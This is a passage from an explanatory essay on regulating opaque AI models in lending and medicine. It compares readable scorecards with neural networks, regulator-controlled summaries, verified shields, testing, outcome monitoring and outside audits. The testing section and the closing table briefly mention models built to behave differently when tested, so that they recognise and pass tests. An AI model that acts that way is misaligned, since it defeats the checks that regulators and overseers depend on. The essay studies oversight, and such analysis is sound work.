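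The dollar value assigned to a mistake is partly a moral choice. A wrongful refusal costs the bank little, but it may keep the borrower from buying a home. If each mistake were counted as a $2,000 loss, the program would no longer be worth having. But a regulator who especially fears disasters might accept a small average loss to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

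The calculation compares a readable program with an unrestricted network. A regulator could instead let the lender keep its complex model but control part of what the model does. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out mathematically when this is better than requiring a simple model.

In their theory, the lender chooses a scoring formula that serves its own interests, and the regulator wants something slightly different, such as fewer loans that would go bad in a recession. The regulator can't take in the whole formula, so it sees only a summary, which is a linear regression of the scores on a few characteristics. It can tell the lender what that summary must look like, and the lender complies but still serves its own interests in everything the summary leaves out.

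One of their examples involves home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. Having one may be a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a recession. The table adds some invented scores, for four equally common types of applicant. The regulator wants the lender to take ten points off anyone with a credit line:

| Applicant | Lender's choice | Regulator's choice | Simple rule based on past defaults | Complex model, regulator controls past defaults | Complex model, regulator controls credit lines |
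|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 90 |
| No default, credit line | 96 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 86 |
| Past default, no credit line | 70 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Past default, credit line | 60 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

The simple rule gives the regulator complete control, but it ignores credit lines, so its scores are off by ten points for everyone with a past default. If the regulator controls how the complex model treats past defaults, it can lower the scores on average, but the lender still decides how to treat credit lines, and every score is off by five points. The regulator gets exactly the scores it wants if it instead controls how the model treats credit lines.

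In general, the regulator does better with the complex model when

average of (L − R − best summary)² < average of (R − best simple rule)²

where L is the lender's preferred score and R is the regulator's. In words, a short summary has to capture their disagreement better than a simple rule can capture what the regulator wants. The right-hand side is 52 in this example. The left-hand side is 25 if the summary covers past defaults and zero if it covers credit lines. An explanation aimed at the conflict of interest therefore works better than one that describes the model's behaviour in general.

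Simple rules are sometimes the better choice. If the regulator wants the lender to ignore credit lines and give a score of 93 to everyone without a past default and 65 to everyone with one, the simple rule does exactly that. The lender's model raises scores for credit lines in one group and lowers them in the other, so controlling one characteristic can't undo the effect. A ban on complex models makes most sense when the disagreement is large or too complicated to summarise, or when simple models lose little accuracy.

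The two sides may also agree about how risky each person is but care about different people. For example, a company might build a medical screening tool around its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys it treats older patients. A simple tool has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other. With enough data, a flexible tool can be accurate for both, so Blattner and colleagues find that limiting its complexity only does harm.

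### The test on credit records

The researchers tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files belonging to people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files, using 518 variables, to predict who would default within two years, and tested the trees on the rest. The lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repaying of at least 85%. The imaginary regulator wanted a smaller gap between minority applicants and others. The files didn't record race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated them from names and addresses.

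| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple formula | 1.8 | 0.1103 |

The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome. With either restriction, the trees had a smaller gap and a smaller error than the simple formula. The general summary used the five variables that best predicted default, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary used the five that best predicted minority status, including average card limits and whether people paid off their cards in full.

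In a second test, the regulator cared only about errors in a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people who had recently failed to get a credit card, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would in normal times. The error in a recession was 0.1555 for trees with a targeted summary, 0.1752 for the regulator's preferred simple formula, and 0.1778 for unrestricted trees. The regulator would therefore have preferred even a simple formula to unrestricted trees. The lender also did better with the targeted summary than with the regulator's formula, though by its own priorities it would have done slightly better still with a simple formula it chose itself.

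These results are weaker evidence against a mandate than they look, because the "simple formula" was a linear regression on five variables. A logistic regression, the method behind ordinary scorecards, almost matched the trees when it used all 518 variables. Given one person who repaid and one who defaulted, it ranked them correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the trees. Few people could make sense of 518 terms, but a good scorecard with 20 lines might come closer to the trees than the five-variable formula did. The researchers got similar results when they allowed ten or twenty variables instead of five, but those formulas were still linear and lacked the bands that make a scorecard flexible. A commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.1031, the same as the trees with the targeted summary.

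A regulator who read the summaries one line at a time could also easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the general summary of the unrestricted trees, having more accounts at least 60 days overdue seemed to *lower* the risk of default, because the summary also included the share of accounts ever overdue, and the two measures overlap.

A bigger limitation is that the regulator has to know which problem to look for. Nobody would have designed a summary to check whether a chest X-ray network relied on the word "portable". Targeted summaries work well for a known conflict of interest, but the hidden failure in the break-even example could be one neither side has thought of. The regulator also needs the legal power to impose its preference. Regulation B no longer covers unintended gaps, so a US regulator might be able to measure the gap but not make the lender close it.

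### Who would gain and who would lose

If a strict rule took effect today, it would exclude general-purpose models from every decision it covered, because nobody can turn one into a readable program. A bank could still have a language model write a scorecard or draft a letter, but couldn't let it decide applications. If the rule covered medical advice, a hospital would have to withdraw its chatbot.

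The requirement would most help people whom a hidden fault would otherwise have hurt, though few of them would ever know it. Companies that sell scorecards and other rule-based software would get more business, and developers of general-purpose models would lose some. Patients who struggle to see a doctor would lose a source of advice. Some borrowers would lose a chance of credit, such as a man with no credit record whose bank statements show three years of rent paid on time. A language model can read those statements, but a scorecard can't take them into account unless someone adds an item for them.

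The requirement could increase or reduce competition among lenders. If inspection costs every lender $200,000 a year, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each decision at a bank that makes a million of them and $10 at a bank that makes 20,000. Large banks also have more old loans to build a good scorecard from. But a scorecard is cheap to run, and a small bank with few records could distil one from a model trained on much more data. If the regulator published every program, a new lender could start by copying a rival's. That would help borrowers in the short run but give the rival less reason to develop a better program.

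If a rule excludes a model, a person may make the decisions instead. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, note that a regulator can examine an algorithm after training and before anyone uses it, but cannot do the same with human judgement. Even if a loan officer judged 10,000 invented applications, nobody could be sure she would decide real ones the same way. Although replacing networks with scorecards would make decisions easier to check, a strict rule might make them harder to check if people's intuition replaced the networks instead.

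### Should uses that nobody can inspect wait?

Some of these losses would be temporary if researchers eventually learned to turn large models into readable programs. Ball doubts that they ever will. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, he writes that the world contains far more separate pieces of information than a network has weights, so a network has to pack many concepts into the same units. Engineers could in theory build a network big enough to give each piece its own unit, but he thinks it would merely copy the training data. In his view, the compression that makes a network hard to read also makes it intelligent.

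Ball quotes Chris Olah, a leading Anthropic researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, who suggested that most of a network's concepts may be so rare that researchers can't effectively observe them, like "dark matter". More measurement wouldn't necessarily help, because researchers can already measure every number in a network exactly. Ball still expects engineers to make networks fairly, and perhaps very, predictable. He could therefore accept a rule about how reliably a model behaves, but if he is right, a rule requiring a readable program would permanently ban such models.

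This is a conjecture based largely on what other complex systems, such as markets and evolution, are like. Some small networks have short descriptions, including the one that turned out to be a three-line program. But those networks did exact tasks, and Ball's argument is more convincing for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), who study the insides of networks, are more optimistic. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, they say people can learn to understand even AI that knows more than they do. Researchers can examine every calculation in a network, which they can't do with the mind of a cleverer human. Researchers have already extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Bau, McGrath and colleagues expect full understanding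 to take years longer than building the AI, and say that "many ambitious AI applications cannot be built" until then.

They ask the US government for research money, technical standards and access to models, and don't propose a ban. They also have an interest in the answer, since Bau directs a project that gives researchers such access and McGrath co-founded a company that sells tools for understanding AI. Their view still supports a case for delaying the most serious uses. If understanding is slow but achievable, a ban would be temporary and would give developers a strong reason to pay for the research. Waiting also does little harm when an older method works nearly as well. A bank that waits ten years to let a language model decide loans can use a scorecard in the meantime, and avoids the risk of learning a decade later that the model was refusing people for a bad reason.

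The same argument is weaker for a patient who would get no advice without a chatbot. And if Ball is right, the wait will never end. Legislators who can't tell which side is right could write a rule that expires after five years unless they renew it, so that they have to review what the research has achieved and what people have gone without.

### A readable rule on top of a network

A partial substitute is to let a network read images or text and have a short, readable rule make the decision. A network might check a brain recording for each pattern on the 2HELPS2B card, such as brief rhythmic bursts, and the card would then convert the results into a risk of seizure. For a loan, a language model could fill in a form from the applicant's documents and quote the sentence that supports each entry.

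An inspector can read the whole decision rule and notice if it gives points for the wrong things. A doctor or a clerk can check individual entries against the recording or the document. They can't do this for a "risk indicator" that comes from a neural network hidden in the scorecard.

The weak point is that the network can misread findings. If it gets each of six findings right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right for only 83% of patients. Staff could catch many of these mistakes but would probably stop checking if the network was nearly always right. The network should give the rule a plain yes or no for each finding, because decimals such as 0.62 or 0.67 may carry other information about the patient that the rule's readers don't know is there. The rule also can't use anything that isn't on the list of findings, however important.

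### A program that can overrule a network

Another arrangement lets the network keep control most of the time. *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification* (Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues, 2021) describes a design by Zhu and colleagues in which engineers train a network to control a system, then produce an ordinary program that imitates it. The program acts as a shield for the network, and the engineers verify the program instead of the network.

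A shield could be a program that keeps a warehouse cart from hitting walls. The cart can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v metres per second it needs v² ÷ 4 metres to stop. If the network outputs a speed of 5 metres per second when the cart is 8 metres from a wall, the program allows it, because the cart could stop in 6.25 metres. If the network outputs 6 metres per second, the cart would need 9 metres, so the program overrules the network and brakes. The engineers only have to prove that the program always leaves the cart enough room to stop, and the proof holds whatever speed the network outputs.

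The proof fails if a wet floor makes the brakes work half as well as the formula assumes. The shield also doesn't prevent bad choices that break no stated limit, such as driving in circles all day. It suits medicine doses and machinery, where engineers can state the worst outcomes exactly. It would be much less useful in lending, because no formula identifies a wrongful refusal when it happens.

Engineers also need a way to extract the program from a trained network. Kobayashi and colleagues read conditions such as 2x + 3y + 9 < 0 from a small network's weights, several of which were in a ratio of roughly 2 to 3 to 9. But they had designed the network for this purpose and chosen problems with fairly simple answers.

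### Testing, monitoring and outside audit

The remaining substitutes work on any model. Testing before release can prevent harm, but it often misses rare faults. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a test on 10,000 random applicants has a 37% chance of missing it. A regulator can improve the odds by choosing difficult cases, much as bank supervisors test whether a bank would survive a recession. But the regulator still has to think of the right cases, and a dishonest lender may have built its model to behave differently when tested.

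Outcome monitoring avoids both problems because it uses real decisions. The Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance* recommends treating AI lending like fuel economy, for which US regulators have set targets since 1975 without rewriting them for each new invention. The comparison holds for freedom to innovate, but outcomes are harder to measure in lending. A carmaker can measure fuel economy in a day, while loans take years to turn out well or badly, and refused applications produce no repayment record.

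Results also depend on luck. Gillis and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that chooses between a risky model and a cautious one. The economy has an even chance of turning out well or badly. The lender's data sometimes show in advance that it will go badly, and only then does the regulator want the cautious model. The lender always wants the risky one. Checking whether the lender made a reasonable choice, given its data, costs the regulator c points:

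| Rule | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban the risky model | 2.5 | 2 |
| Punish bad results heavily | 2.5 | 2 |
| Check every model before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Check only after a bad result | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

A heavy punishment for bad results deters the lender from using the risky model even when it is the right choice. A lighter punishment would work in this example, but not in every version of it. Checking the lender's choice works better because it separates bad decisions from bad luck. Checking only after a bad result produces the same behaviour at a quarter of the cost, but by then some borrowers already have loans they can't repay.

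The ban does no better on average than having no rule, but it guarantees the regulator 2 points in any economy. Without the ban, the regulator loses a point on the risky model in a bad economy. A very cautious regulator could therefore prefer the ban, especially if checking is expensive.

For general-purpose models, checking usually means an outside audit, and what auditors can find depends on what the developer lets them see. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs, lets researchers run their own code on a model's internal calculations but not copy its weights. Bau and colleagues propose it mainly for research and new products, but auditors could use the same arrangement to look for bad answers and their causes while the developer kept its weights secret. They would still be limited by how little anyone understands about those calculations.

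| Substitute | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network feeding a readable rule | Unreasonable decision rules, and misreadings that staff check | Misreadings that nobody checks, and facts that the rule has no place for |
| Verified program that overrules a network | Any action that breaks a stated limit | Bad actions within the limits, and wrong assumptions about the world |
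| Testing before release | Common faults, and rare ones that testers think of | Other rare faults, and models that recognise tests |
| Outcome monitoring | Rising defaults, and gaps in approval rates | Wrongful refusals, and harm that takes years to appear |
| Outside audit | Faults that the developer overlooked or hid | Faults that auditors don't look for or can't recognise |

None of these substitutes depends on the others, so a regulator could require several at once. The better they work together, the less a readable program adds. In the break-even example, if they cut the yearly chance of a hidden failure from 4% to 2% while the lender keeps its network, replacing the network would lower it only to 1%. That reduction is worth $3 million a year, less than the $5 million the extra mistakes would cost. But if the substitutes cut the chance only to 3.5%, replacing the network would save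 $7.5 million a year and still be worth it.
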